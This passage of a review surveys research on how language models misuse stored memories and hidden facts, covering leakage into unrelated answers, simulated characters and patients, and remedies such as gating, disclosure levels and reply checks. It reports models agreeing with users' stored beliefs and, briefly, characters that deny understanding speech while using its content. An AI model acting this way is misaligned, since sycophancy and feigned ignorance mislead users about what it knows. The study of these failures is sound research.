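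The benchmark has 200 test items for each fault and 100 in which the model *should* use a memory. Each item has a question and four to 16 memories. The model Kimi-K2-Thinking scores the replies. On the items for the two faults, the tested model replies three times and fails the item if any reply fails. On the items where it should use a memory, it replies once and fails if it misses any relevant memory. The table shows failure rates in percent for six of the 18 models.

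| Model | Leakage | Agreement | Useful memory missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0 | 59.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 | 88.0 | 53.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0 | 87.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5 | 100.0 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4 | 86.0 | 100.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 91.0 | 100.0 | 12.0 |
| Median of all 18 | 53.0 | 97.8 | 16.5 |

GPT-4o leaks little, but it also misses about half of the useful memories, so it may just be using its memories less. Claude Opus 4.5's results are more encouraging, because it leaks on 18% of the items and almost never misses a memory it needs. This shows that a model can ignore irrelevant memories and still use the relevant ones. No model did well on agreement.

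These figures don't estimate how often memory causes such failures in ordinary conversation, because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for questions and memories on which models failed, then filtered them on further models. The filtering alone raised leakage by about 15 points. The three-reply rule also raises the figures. On a single reply, the median failure rates are 28% for leakage and 87% for agreement. The judge was also stricter than the human annotator, who would have passed eight of the 25 replies it failed for leakage in a hand-checked sample.

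Some of the items are also debatable. In one, a user who has feared deep water since nearly drowning on a scuba trip asks for visually stunning documentaries about the deep sea. The benchmark counts a warning about the phobia as a fault, but a friend who knew about the accident might well mention it, preferably briefly, before recommending some films.

The evidence that memories cause the failures is stronger than the evidence for any particular rate. When the researchers gave models the same questions with memories from other items, agreement failures fell from 59–100%, depending on the model, to 6–42%, and leakage fell from 4–59.5% to 2–20%. With no memories at all, five models still failed about 30% of the agreement items on average. Some of those failures are ordinary sycophancy. Others may be judging errors, because the judge had access to the stored beliefs and may have marked down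 replies that agreed with them by chance.

The faults also appeared at similar rates when the question came at the end of a conversation of three to five turns. However, GPT-5.2 missed useful memories in 46% of natural conversations, up from 26% when the question stood alone, perhaps because the conversation contained enough related material to answer the question.

### Influence without mention

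All of these tests have a judge read the reply. A memory can also change a reply in ways that no reader would notice, such as small shifts in length, format or word choice. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues examined this in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), using Claude Opus 4.6 and one of the CIMemories users. They found that replies to routine tasks carried statistical traces of which memories had been in the prompt, including memories that the replies never discussed.

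A judge that looked for stated facts did little better than chance at telling whether a memory had been present. It scored 0.058 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.319 for a statistical classifier trained on the model's replies. The gap was smaller when the classifier was allowed only as many false alarms as the judge. It then detected 14.0% of the memories that were present, and the judge detected 8.2%. The result needs repeating with more users and models, but it shows that a check for stated facts can miss a memory's influence.

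This influence isn't always harmful. Ruth may be glad if the memory of her father makes the counsellor's tone a little gentler when she talks about her shifts. But a developer who wants a memory to have no effect can't confirm that by checking whether the replies mention it. Zhang's fictional characters posed a similar problem when they looked in the right place for an object without saying how they knew. A memory that never enters the prompt can't influence a reply, which is also the reasoning behind gating for clinical roles.

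### Sorting memories by area of life

A milder remedy keeps every memory in the prompt but groups them under headings. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have a model sort the memories under headings such as health, employment and housing before the assistant reads them. One version uses eleven fixed headings, while another lets the sorting model add its own, such as family. They tested both versions on PersistBench with seven models and compared them with similarity retrieval, which keeps only the memories close enough in meaning to the question. The table shows average failure rates in percent.

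| Memories in the prompt | Leakage | Useful memory missed |
|---|---|---|
| All, as a plain list | 56.2 | 23.3 |
| All, under fixed headings | 50.5 | 24.4 |
| All, under flexible headings | 47.4 | 20.7 |
| Only those similar to the question | 24.4 | 71.3 |

Flexible headings reduced leakage in all seven models, by 8.8 points on average and by 14 in the best case (DeepSeek V3.2, from 69% to 55%). Useful memory did not get worse, but its slight improvement is too small to rely on. A third version, which divided each area into subtopics, reduced leakage by only 4.2 points on average.

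Nearly half of the leakage items still fail under flexible headings. The method works best when a memory clearly belongs to one area, but many important memories don't. The memory about Ruth's father could go under family or health, and it is relevant to her smoking either way. The benchmark's memory lists are also short, and nobody has shown that headings still help when an assistant has hundreds of memories.

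Similarity retrieval cuts leakage much further, but mostly by discarding memories, including useful ones. When Pulipaka and colleagues tested a stricter setting, leakage fell from 50% to zero, but the share of items missing a useful memory rose from 20% to 97%. Letting a second model choose the memories was a better compromise. Leakage fell from 50% to 31%, and the share of items missing a useful memory rose only from 19% to 27%.

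Neither headings nor a model that selects memories did much to reduce agreement with the user. With headings, the failure rate fell from 96.5% to around 95%. This is expected because the belief that causes the failure is usually about the subject of the question. An opinion on taxidermy is relevant to decorating a lodge, so a relevance filter lets it through. The model needs to treat it as the user's opinion rather than a fact about lodges, and sorting memories doesn't teach it to do so.

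### Checking who is present

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, takes a stricter approach for assistants that talk to several people on their owner's behalf. Each memory carries a label listing everyone who was present when the assistant recorded it. Before a memory enters the prompt, a program compares that list with the people in the current conversation and applies one rule:

V ⊆ A

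where V is the set of people who can see the current conversation and A is the memory's original audience. Everyone now present must have been there when the assistant learned the fact.

Suppose Ruth tells the assistant about her father while they are alone. If her sister then joins the conversation, V is {Ruth, sister} and A is {Ruth}, so the program leaves the memory out. The assistant can mention a plan that Ruth made in a group chat with her sister and brother when she is talking to her sister alone, because both of them know about it. If the program can't identify who is present, it treats everyone as possibly present and admits only public facts.

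In 79 synthetic scenarios, no forbidden memory entered the prompt. Liu points out that this holds by construction, since nothing a user says can change how the program compares two lists. The result shows that the software applied the rule correctly, given accurate records of who was present, but not how well the rule would serve real users. The rule also blocks some information that everyone present already knows. If Ruth's brother and sister each learned of her plan to quit in separate chats, the assistant can't draw on either chat when all three are together. Liu accepts this limitation because working out who knows what from the content would make leaks possible again.

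The rule can keep a secret out of a group chat, but it covers only one part of contextual integrity, the recipient, and only when the recipient is in the conversation. It would allow all of PersistBench's failures, because the user is the only person present and already knows everything in the memories. It would also allow most of the failures in CIMemories. When Ruth drafts a letter to her landlord, the rule can't determine which facts belong in it. She is alone with the assistant, so the rule admits her whole history. Counting the landlord as present would keep out everything she had said in private, including the income figure that he needs.

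Training a model on such decisions might help with the letter. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a trained model's violations on CIMemories stayed below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% before training. But in *Privacy Collapse* (2026), fine-tuning a model to be helpful could make it volunteer sensitive memories where they didn't belong, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

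### What users want to control

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about assistants, mainly ChatGPT, that remember their users. One participant's earlier questions about combustion kept turning up in answers about unrelated coursework, a problem similar to cross-domain leakage.

Some participants wanted to approve a memory before the assistant stored it, or to be told when a new memory replaced an old one. Others asked for timed deletion. One complained that ChatGPT shows when it has updated its memory but not which memories it used for an answer.

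Several participants wanted what amounts to contextual integrity under the user's control. One wanted to use some parts of the memory and not others, another wanted to switch between identities, and a third wanted an incognito window like a browser's. Switching identities would go further than Hannoon and colleagues' headings, because the prompt would leave out any memory that belongs to another identity. The software would also not have to infer which area of life a question belongs to. But Ruth would have to remember to switch, and Zhang and colleagues warn that more controls can mean more effort and fatigue.

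Participants were also uneasy about what an assistant might infer about them. They wanted it to show them its conclusions, such as their profession or location, and let them delete any they disliked. One wanted to see how confident the assistant was in each inference. If a user deletes a conclusion but the memories that led to it remain, the model may draw the same conclusion again.

The participants were between 19 and 27 years old, mostly students, and some had never used a memory feature, so some of their requests were hypothetical. Several misunderstood how the feature worked, including at least two who believed that an assistant remembers things only within a single conversation. Someone who believes that has little reason to look for the settings, and may tell the assistant things they would not want it to remember.

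## How much control do written instructions give?

The easiest remedy for a character who knows or tells too much is a better prompt. If Dana keeps mentioning the nicotine patches, a developer can add a sentence saying that she hasn't read the counsellor's note, without changing the rest of the system. But Dana may still mention the patches, or become so careful that she stops mentioning her night shifts too. Zhang's study of what characters can see and hear measures both leaks and permitted use, so most of the figures for simple instructions come from that one preprint. Leaks are again given in points of net use.

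### Stating the boundary

In Zhang's first study, the basic prompt only lists the languages a character speaks. Adding a sentence that says which language the character doesn't speak cut net use by 32.7 points, about half of the original 66.7. But the effect varied widely between models. Net use fell below 20 points in only three of the 11 open-weight models, and six stayed between 39 and 69. When the companion asked what had been said, the added sentence lowered net use from 71 points to 21 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but only from 26 to 22 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. In about one in twenty replies from the open-weight models, the character denied understanding the speech but used its content anyway.

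Where a prompt states the boundary also matters. In the second study, one version of the scene record listed who had perceived each event, and another attached a flag to the event itself. With the flag, models leaked 18 to 33 points less for speech and hidden actions, but only 3 points less for private messages. Adding a written rule to the flag reduced leaks of unheard speech, hidden actions and private messages by a further 18 to 38 points, but leaks of foreign speech by only 4. For Dana, this suggests marking the note itself as unread and repeating the point in words.

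A developer with many facts to protect would rather write one general rule. In the third study, Zhang added a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand. Net use fell from 82 to 62 points for foreign speech and from 87 to 68 for unheard speech, while permitted use fell by 9 points from 88%. This is a poor result, because most of the leak remains and the character also says less of what it should. The general rule may have achieved less than a sentence about one particular limit because the model had to decide which facts the rule covered. A system prompt with a similar instruction, to preserve visible knowledge boundaries, roughly halved the leak of foreign speech in Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B but did not reduce it in Qwen3.5-9B, where it stayed at about 84 points.

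Worked examples in the prompt cut net use by 40.4 points in the four models Zhang tried them on. This result is exploratory, and examples of characters saying they don't know something could also teach a model to respond that way when it shouldn't.

### Asking the model to work out what the character knows

With the *list-first prompt*, the model must first "list only what X can perceive and understand right now", where X is the character, and then answer from that list. CHARM had already given some reason to expect this to help, because GPT-4o kept to a character's limits much better once it had stated them in the conversation.

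On average, the list-first prompt cut net use by 64.7%, so a leak of 70 points would fall to about 25. Permitted use, which Zhang measured on speech translated for the character, fell by only 2 points. The result depends on what the model lists. Four models (Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Seed-OSS-36B) wrote lists without the hidden facts and then leaked almost nothing. But GLM-4.7-Flash named the hidden object or place in 91% of its lists for foreign speech, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 53%. Six models listed unheard speech as heard in 39% to 93% of cases.

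Zhang advises checking the list for inaccessible content. A program can do this only if it has a record of which facts the character can't access, and a developer with that record could leave those facts out of the prompt instead. The list-first prompt is therefore most useful when no such record exists, and then a person has to read sample lists during testing.

The evidence that leaks fall is stronger than the evidence that permitted use falls only slightly. Zhang's test required net use to fall by at least half and permitted use by no more than 5 points. The full set of scenes passed, but several subsets did not, including Chinese speech, where permitted use fell by 5.1 points.

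*Self-filtering* requires more of the model, which has to rewrite the scene to include only what the character can access. The table compares its results with those of the written rule from the second study, averaged over six models and 48 scenes.

| What is hidden | Net use: record alone | Net use: with rule | Net use: self-filter | Permitted use (%): record alone | Permitted use (%): with rule | Permitted use (%): self-filter |
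|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unheard speech | 57.2 | 34.4 | 47.7 | 89.7 | 93.4 | 93.5 |
| Foreign speech | 31.0 | 32.3 | 2.0 | 91.5 | 95.6 | 62.9 |
| Hidden action | 45.7 | 27.2 | 22.2 | 79.3 | 96.6 | 81.5 |
| Private message | 56.8 | 31.3 | 4.8 | 94.2 | 96.8 | 53.0 |

Self-filtering nearly stops the leak of foreign speech and private messages, but it also lowers permitted use by 29 and 41 points, respectively. Qwen3.8-27B's filter returned only "Casey says something in Japanese" even when the character spoke Japanese, so permitted use fell from 86% to 0%. The model seems to have dropped the content because it was in Japanese, without checking who could understand it. A simulated client with such a filter would leak very little but teach a trainee nothing. With the written rule, the models leak far more foreign speech and private messages than with the self-filter, slightly more about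 hidden actions, and less unheard speech. But the rule never lowers permitted use, and raises it by 17 points for actions.

Developers can also let the model reason before it answers, which requires no prompt writing. Zhang tried this with seven open-weight models. On average, net use of foreign speech stayed the same and net use of unheard speech fell by 8.5 points. Nearly all of that fall came from Qwen3.8-27B, which dropped from 73 points to 18 while its permitted use rose from 61% to 100%. GLM-4.7-Flash got worse on foreign speech, rising from 63 points to 89. In one case it wrote in its reasoning that two people were gossiping "in a language he doesn't understand", then said in its reply where the wallet was.

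More reasoning did help Claude Sonnet 5.5. At high effort, its net use of foreign speech fell from 26 points to 3, and permitted use stayed at 100%. So reasoning can solve the problem in some models, but developers can't assume it will work in every model.

### Rewriting the whole profile

Wang and colleagues designed a longer prompt, MRPrompt, to improve how a model uses everything in a profile. It combines a format for the profile with a procedure for using it. They tested MRPrompt on their benchmark of characters from novels.

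The format, called the Narrative Schema, begins with the character's name, relationships, a summary and a few core traits, each with a short explanation. It then lists the character's facets, one for each kind of situation. In Tom Sawyer's facet for chores and other dull tasks, he pretends to enjoy the work and persuades others to take it over. The cue phrases for this facet include "boring chores" and "exclusive opportunity".

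The procedure is called the Magic-If Protocol, after an exercise by the acting teacher Konstantin Stanislavski in which actors ask what they would do if they were in the character's situation. It has four steps:

1. Take the core traits as a stable identity.
2. Read the dialogue for cues and choose the facet that fits best.
3. Apply the limits on what the character can know at this point.
4. Reply naturally in the character's voice.

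If somebody asks about an event in the character's future, the character may hesitate or guess, but shouldn't announce what will happen. The whole profile stays in the prompt, and the model alone selects which parts to use.

In this format, two parts of Dana's profile might look like this:

| Field | Smoking at work | Her father |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Somebody asks when or why she smokes | Somebody asks about her family or her fears about smoking |
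| Cue phrases | "work", "stress", "when do you smoke" | "parents", "illness in the family", "what worries you" |
| Time scope | Any session | Only once she trusts the counsellor |
| Emotional state | Tired, matter-of-fact | Guarded, later sad |
| Behaviour | Says that she works nights and that a cigarette calms her | Until then, gives a short answer and changes the subject. Afterwards, says that he died of lung cancer |
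| Thinking | Getting through the shift comes before her health | Avoiding pity comes before being understood |
| Fit with core traits | Shows her practical side | Shows how private she is |

This version has a place for the condition on her father's death, but the condition doesn't fit there naturally. Wang and colleagues use the time scope for phases of a story, such as "early life", and a model can tell more easily that Tom is still a boy than that Dana has begun to trust somebody. The cue phrases could even work against the condition, because a counsellor may ask about illness in the family in the second minute, before Dana has begun to trust them.

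Filling in the fields also took some invention. Dana's dislike of pity, for example, is not among her four facts. For the benchmark, GPT-4.1 drafted the profiles, and people corrected them against the novels. Dana has no novel to check against, so her profile could contain an ungrounded statement before the dialogue starts.

#### What the parts contribute

Wang and colleagues tested the two parts separately on two small models, using the same scores out of 10 as before.

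| Model and prompt | Anchoring | Selecting | Bounding | Enacting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary profile | 8.00 | 8.36 | 7.73 | 7.34 | 7.85 |
| with protocol only | 8.17 | 8.42 | 7.71 | 7.41 | 7.93 |
| with schema only | 8.30 | 8.24 | 7.77 | 7.58 | 7.97 |
| with both | 8.35 | 8.42 | 7.81 | 7.71 | 8.07 |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat, ordinary profile | 8.06 | 8.35 | 7.67 | 7.36 | 7.86 |
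| with protocol only | 8.11 | 8.34 | 7.68 | 7.36 | 7.87 |
| with schema only | 8.32 | 8.44 | 7.72 | 7.67 | 8.04 |
| with both | 8.32 | 8.47 | 7.80 | 7.65 | 8.06 |

The schema contributes more than the protocol in both models. Adding the protocol to an ordinary profile barely raises GLM-4-9B-Chat's average. But dividing a profile into fields isn't enough by itself. When Wang and colleagues tried a simpler profile card, with short trait labels and key scenes but no cue phrases, selecting got slightly worse in all seven small models they tested. Length doesn't explain the gains either, since in English the MRPrompt version is shorter than the ordinary profile (about 3,040 tokens against 3,730 for Qwen3-4B).

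In the averages Wang and colleagues report, MRPrompt improves anchoring and enacting more than selecting and bounding. For Qwen3-8B, anchoring rises from 8.07 to 8.43 and enacting from 7.45 to 7.76, while selecting rises only from 8.42 to 8.44 and bounding from 7.84 to 7.85. The other six small models follow the same pattern. Averaged over all seven, anchoring gains about 0.42 points, enacting 0.39, selecting 0.17 and bounding 0.15. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that the largest gains are in selecting and bounding, which would make MRPrompt a promising remedy for leaks.

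One result supports the claim, though it is hard to see after the scores are converted to the human rater's scale. Before conversion, the English score for handling out-of-scope questions rose by about 1 to 1.7 points in each of the seven models, the largest average gain on any of the 16 scores. So MRPrompt may well help a character admit ignorance. But the judge and the human rater agreed least on this score, and the corresponding Chinese score hardly changed on average. For Qwen3-8B, the Chinese score fell from 8.43 to 7.79. Even in the unconverted ratings, bounding as a whole gains less than anchoring.

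Larger models gained little or nothing. Qwen3-Max's average went from 8.08 to 8.07, as its bounding score rose slightly but its selecting score fell from 8.41 to 8.22. GLM-4.7's average went from 8.11 to 8.13. With one run per model, these changes could easily be noise.

None of the eight measures covers premature disclosure, but one example that Wang and colleagues discuss comes close. In *A Tale of Two Cities*, Doctor Manette makes Charles Darnay promise to keep his real name secret until his wedding morning. The request is odd, and it weighs on Darnay. GLM-4-9B-Chat, playing Darnay, agreed politely whichever version of the profile it was given, and with MRPrompt its Darnay called the matter "but a small thing". He kept the secret, but nothing in the reply suggested that it troubled him. A trainee talking to a Dana who responded this way would have no sign that there was anything to ask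 about.

### Giving every fact a disclosure level

Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, deal with the timing of disclosure directly. Their system, PsyCPG, turns clinical records into profiles for simulated psychiatric patients. Besides a life story, each profile has a *fact ledger*, a list that records what kind of fact each entry is, what period it concerns and when the patient may reveal it. There are four disclosure levels, and Dana's facts happen to fit them:

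- *Volunteer it.* She works nights.
- *Mention it when the topic comes up.* Smoking calms her.
- *Tell it only when asked directly.* She wants to quit for her daughter.
- *Withhold it at first because it is sensitive.* Her father died of lung cancer.

In a sample profile, a woman with a persistent fear of serious disease is allowed to volunteer the fear, but she must wait until it is relevant to mention that she has stopped going out. Across the 212 profiles that passed the quality checks, patients are allowed to volunteer only 404 of 2,480 facts.

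However, the prompt contains all of the facts from the first turn, and the levels are instructions to the model. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that with such controls "assignment does not establish compliance". For example, the patient can still reveal a fact labeled "withhold at first" in its second reply.

Their expert test suggests that the patients comply fairly often. Two psychologists interviewed GPT-5.6 Terra as it played patients from 30 cases, once with a PsyCPG profile and once with the raw clinical record and an instruction to play the patient. The psychologists didn't know which version they were interviewing. They judged that the patient disclosed too much or had too much insight in 11 of the 30 interviews with the raw record, but in only three of the 30 with a PsyCPG profile. At least one error of any kind appeared in 16 interviews with the raw record and four with a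 PsyCPG profile.

The study doesn't directly measure permitted use, but the diagnoses are a rough substitute. The psychologists' first diagnosis matched the intended one in 29 cases with PsyCPG and 24 without it, so the patients hadn't become too secretive to diagnose. PsyCPG may also have made the cases easier to diagnose, because it can add experiences typical of the diagnosis.

The test doesn't show how much the disclosure levels contributed. The PsyCPG patients also had a fuller life story, personality traits and guidance on their behaviour, any of which could have made them less like a talking medical record, and the psychologists judged each interview as a whole. Mohammadi and colleagues could check directly whether the model obeys the levels by using the ledger to count how often a patient in the transcripts revealed a fact before its level allowed.

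### When an instruction is enough

Most of the proprietary models hardly leak foreign speech even with the basic prompt, so adding a sentence of instruction can reduce the leakage only slightly. For models that leak more, an instruction is enough if it works in tests on that model and an occasional slip does little harm.

Slips add up over a session, however. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rate for foreign speech at high effort is roughly 3%. At that rate, if each session had five independent chances to give a secret away, about one session in seven would contain a leak. That may be acceptable in a game or informal practice, but in an exam that tests whether trainees can draw the secret out, it would give some of them the answer.

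An instruction that works in one prompt may fail in another. In Zhang's first study, a sentence about the language barrier cut the leak of foreign speech by 32.7 points. In the second study, a written rule about the same barrier cut it by only 4 points, and in four of the models it raised the leak by about 6 points. Part of the difference is that the second study added the rule to prompts that already had a flag. But changing only the layout of the scene record made Gemma-4-31B leak speech that it had previously withheld.

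A developer should therefore test an instruction inside the finished prompt, with the model and reasoning setting that trainees will use. In half of the test scenes, the character should be free to share the fact, because a model that has merely become silent would pass the rest.

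## What is gained by withholding knowledge from the model until it is needed?

An instruction to hold a fact back works only if the model follows it. Gating avoids relying on the model's compliance by keeping the fact out of the prompt until the role may use it. However, the developer has to specify when each fact can be revealed, and the model has to play a character without knowing that character's secrets.

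### How a gate works

Details vary between systems, but a full version has six steps. The first happens once, before the conversation, and the others happen on every turn.

1. Tag each fact with who may know it and when the role may tell it.
2. Read the state of the conversation, such as what the counsellor has asked and how she has behaved.
3. Choose the facts whose conditions now hold.
4. Build the prompt from those facts, the role's fixed traits and the dialogue so far.
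5. Generate a reply.
6. Check the reply against the full profile, and reject it if it reveals or invents something.

Dana's facts might be tagged as follows. Her night work has no condition, so it is always available. The calming effect of smoking becomes available when her smoking habits come up, and the fact about her daughter when the counsellor asks why she wants to quit. Her father's death becomes available only once the counsellor has touched on her family and a trust score that starts at 0 has reached 3. Only the counsellor may know what the private note about patches says, so the program never adds it to Dana's prompt, which says instead that the counsellor wrote something down.

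| What the counsellor says | What the program reads | What the prompt holds |
|---|---|---|
| Asks when Dana smokes most | Topic: smoking habits. Trust: 0 | Night work, the calming effect, the counsellor writing something down |
| Soon afterwards, asks whether lung disease runs in the family | Topic: family. Trust: 1 | The same, plus a line saying that Dana changes the subject when people ask about her parents |
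| Much later, remarks that Dana went quiet about her family and that they can leave it there | Topic: family. Trust: 3 | Night work, the calming effect, the counsellor writing something down, her father's death |

On the second turn, the question is about the right subject but trust is too low, so Dana says she would rather stick to talking about smoking. On the third, both conditions are met, so she can tell the counsellor about her father but doesn't have to. The prompt never mentions her daughter, because nobody has asked why she wants to quit. The program that checks the replies can have access to the whole profile throughout, because it doesn't write any of her replies.

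### Hiding the fact without hiding the event

Dana can see the counsellor writing but can't read the note. Zhang tested a filter called the *character view*, which makes this distinction. It leaves accessible events unchanged and replaces each inaccessible one with whatever the character could still observe.

| What the character cannot access | What the view puts in its place |
|---|---|
| Speech she cannot hear | Nothing |
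| Speech in a language she doesn't know | Alex says something in that language |
| An action she cannot see | Alex appears to put something away |
| A private message to somebody else | Alex visibly sends a message |

Across the 11 open-weight models, the view reduced mean net use from 60.7 points to zero, while permitted use rose by 0.6 points. Four of the models also answered delayed questions and chose where to search. For these four, leaks stayed at zero after four neutral exchanges, and the hidden fact no longer affected where they searched.

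The zero was almost guaranteed, because twin scenes have the same prompt once the view removes the hidden fact. A model with random sampling switched off should then give both the same reply, so any lucky guess cancels out. Qwen3.5-9B, playing Mira, had previously claimed to overhear Alex. Now it answered in both twins that her team hadn't shared its findings yet.

When Zhang deleted the whole event, those four models also stopped leaking, but the characters mentioned the observable part of the event in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% under the view. A character who saw Alex put something away should be able to say so, but without the event, the model has no information that he did anything.

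In a smaller comparison with six models, the view lowered permitted use by 3.7 points for foreign speech and 3.3 points for private messages, far less than self-filtering did. It also doesn't help a model use the knowledge it has. Characters reported actions they had seen in 80.5% of replies under the view, but in 96.6% when the model received the full scene with a written rule. A developer might therefore do best to combine the view with a written rule, though this combination was not tested in that comparison.

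### Tagging a novel by who knows what

Game software already records who was in the room, but for a novel somebody has to create that record. Tang and colleagues did this for eight novels with their system ReverieMem, which attaches to each fact a list of the characters who could know it. A character is listed if they took part in the event, watched it, or belong to an organisation where the fact is public, or if everybody in that world knows it. In *A Study in Scarlet*, for example, Stangerson knows that Drebber went to Euston Station because he travelled with him, and Jefferson Hope knows because he followed them.

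A language model drafted the tags for 12,468 facts, and Tang and colleagues checked them against the novels. When a character answers a question, the program searches only facts tagged for that character, up to the current point in the story. It also retrieves first-person summaries of scenes the character attended.

They tested the system with 4,386 multiple-choice questions. The character could know the answer to 2,442 of them and should decline to answer the other 1,944. In *Dracula*, Dr Seward can say where his patient Renfield ran to one night, because he found him there. He can't say whom Lucy decided to imitate, because she confided that only to her diary. The overall score is a weighted harmonic mean,

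score = 4,386 / (2,442 / recall + 1,944 / refusal)

where recall and refusal are the percentages of correct answers on the two kinds of question. It stays low if either of them is low. GPT-5-mini played the characters under every method.

| Method | Recall (%) | Refusal (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character profile, no retrieval | 36.4 | 38.2 | 37.2 |
| Ordinary retrieval from the novel | 63.8 | 10.0 | 18.9 |
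| BookWorld, the best earlier system | 41.6 | 35.5 | 38.7 |
| ReverieMem | 68.1 | 81.2 | 73.3 |
| ReverieMem without the filter by character | 55.0 | 49.8 | 52.6 |
| ReverieMem with random tags | 30.5 | 77.2 | 41.6 |

Ordinary retrieval greatly improves recall but makes characters answer nine in ten of the questions they should decline. ReverieMem's filter improves recall further and makes characters decline more of these questions, perhaps because searching fewer facts finds more relevant ones.

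The row for random tags shows that wrong labels hardly affect refusal but cut recall by more than half, so the characters often lack facts they should know. A test that counted only leaks would miss most of this damage. If Dana's tags were wrong, she would seem discreet, and a trainee might spend an hour asking about a fact that the program would never release.

ReverieMem's lead over the other systems is harder to interpret, because the same kind of label controls its filter and determines the correct answers. If a tag wrongly marks a fact as unknown to Seward, ReverieMem withholds the fact and gets a point when he declines to answer. The other systems had no such labels. Tang and colleagues leave independent annotation to future work, so the test shows that the filter enforces its tags fairly well, but not how often the tags are right.

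### Letting trust open the gate

What a character in a novel knows depends largely on where that character has been. Dana knows about her father from the start, and what changes is whether she is willing to talk about him. *Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026) makes that willingness a running total. After each thing the trainee says, a model scores it from 0 to 2 on three kinds of empathy and on *exploration*, which means inviting the patient to say more. The program then adds

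0.2 × (0.15 + interpretation + emotional reaction + reflection + 3 × exploration)

to the total, along with a little random noise. The patient is guarded below 4.5, moderately open from 4.5, and fully open from 10. One of the study's patients, a teacher called Sam, begins with only a few neutral facts, such as that work is stressful. At the middle level she can talk about fights with her girlfriend. At the top level she can admit that she looked into the fire at a barbecue and thought about ways to die.

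Facts from higher levels stay out of the prompt, and the patient's long-term memory starts with only guarded-level facts. If memory also held higher-level facts at the start, a question about Sam's weekend might retrieve the barbecue even though the gate had kept it out of the profile.

The weights come from a statistical model of nearly 2,000 hours of real psychotherapy, in which empathy and exploration had about equal effects on patients' openness. But the formula is a poor measure of trust. A turn that scores zero on everything still adds 0.03, so about 150 such turns would reach the middle level. A trainee who asked nine strongly exploratory questions in a row, such as the scoring guide's example "Are you feeling alone?", would reach the top level without showing any empathy. The paper acknowledges that repeating a single skill can keep making the patient more open. The total also doesn't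 fall after a hostile remark.

Twenty clinicians and trainees held 80 sessions with gated and ungated versions of two simulated patients, all played by GPT-4o-mini. On a scale from 1 (guarded) to 3 (sensitive), the gated patients' disclosure rose from about 1 to 2 over the first four-fifths of a session. The ungated patients started at about 1.7 and showed no steady trend. The comparison gives the gate an advantage, because the ungated patients had the sensitive facts from the first turn and were not instructed to hold them back.

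A fairer follow-up replayed the trainees' recorded turns to an ungated patient whose prompt told it to begin guarded and open up gradually. This patient revealed sensitive material on 42% of turns and stayed guarded on 17%, compared with 15% and 53% for the gated patient. The trainees' turns were recorded beforehand and couldn't adapt to the new replies, so these are not rates for live sessions. GPT-4o-mini is also weak by current standards. PsyCPG's patients, played by a much newer model, seldom disclosed too much, although only instructions controlled how much they disclosed.

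The gate also depends on how accurately a model scores the trainee's responses. Agreement between the model's scores and those of trained human raters, where 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for interpretation, 0.73 for exploration, 0.66 for reflection and 0.60 for emotional reactions, so misreadings will be common enough to matter. If the program misses a trainee's warmth, the patient doesn't open up, and the trainee learns that warmth doesn't work. Evoke-Sim carries a similar risk because its rules depend on a model's classification of each question.

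Releasing facts by level is coarse, because a trainee who wins Sam's confidence by talking about work also gets every other fact at that level. Mohta and colleagues give each hidden fact its own opening condition and trust threshold, as in the example with Dana's father. Trust rises when the clinician is considerate, stays the same when she is neutral, and falls when she is dismissive. A separate algorithm chooses the patient's behavior from 672 combinations of feeling, stance, kind of reply and strength, so a patient can become angry without knowing any more or less. The program also removes facts the patient has not yet told from the profile before a model updates the patient's memory. This design is the closest match to what Dana needs, but it is unfinished and has no results yet.

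### Separating what is true from what the patient says

A gate has to decide what the patient may tell, but the clinician can also put things into her mouth. Suppose a patient's profile records five months of low mood and six months of seeing fewer people. An interviewer asks what has changed "during these six months of low mood", and the patient goes along with it. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *PsyInterviewee*, use this example to explain why the conversation should be able to change what a patient discloses and how she behaves, but never the facts about her. They write each reply as

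r = M(T, h, u, D, B)

where M is the model, T the fixed set of facts, h the dialogue so far, u the interviewer's latest remark, D a plan for what to disclose and B a plan for how to behave. Anything missing from T counts as unspecified, so the patient can neither confirm nor deny it. A checking step compares the draft reply with the facts and both plans, and can ask for another attempt.

All of T appears in this formula, so D seems to guide a model that already has the facts instead of withholding them from the model. For Dana's father, D would then work more like PsyCPG's disclosure levels than like a gate.

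In simulated 25-turn interviews with 30 patients, PsyInterviewee's replies stayed closer to the profiles than those of four other simulators. One judge model rated its clinical grounding at 3.68 out of 5, compared with 2.69 for the next best, while another gave the two leading systems 2.31 and 1.37. Both judges favored PsyInterviewee but disagreed on how good its grounding was. The first judge was also the model that played the patients, and no clinician reviewed either judge's ratings. Removing the part that protects the facts lowered grounding from 3.57 to 1.55. Removing the two plans mainly affected how reply length varied with the interviewer's manner and barely changed the rating for handling personal boundaries. The results therefore give much stronger evidence that PsyInterviewee protects facts than that it controls disclosure.

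A simulator can also be consistently wrong. Patient-Ψ, one of the four, scored 4.97 for consistency over the interview but only 1.27 for grounding with the first judge. A trainee who tested the patient's story by asking the same question twice would have found nothing wrong.

### Checking the reply

Choosing the right facts doesn't stop the model from adding others, so some systems check what it wrote. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) tests diagnostic models on simulated patients who forget, exaggerate, ramble and misuse medical terms. The model playing the patient has the whole medical record except the diagnosis, which a real patient wouldn't know either.

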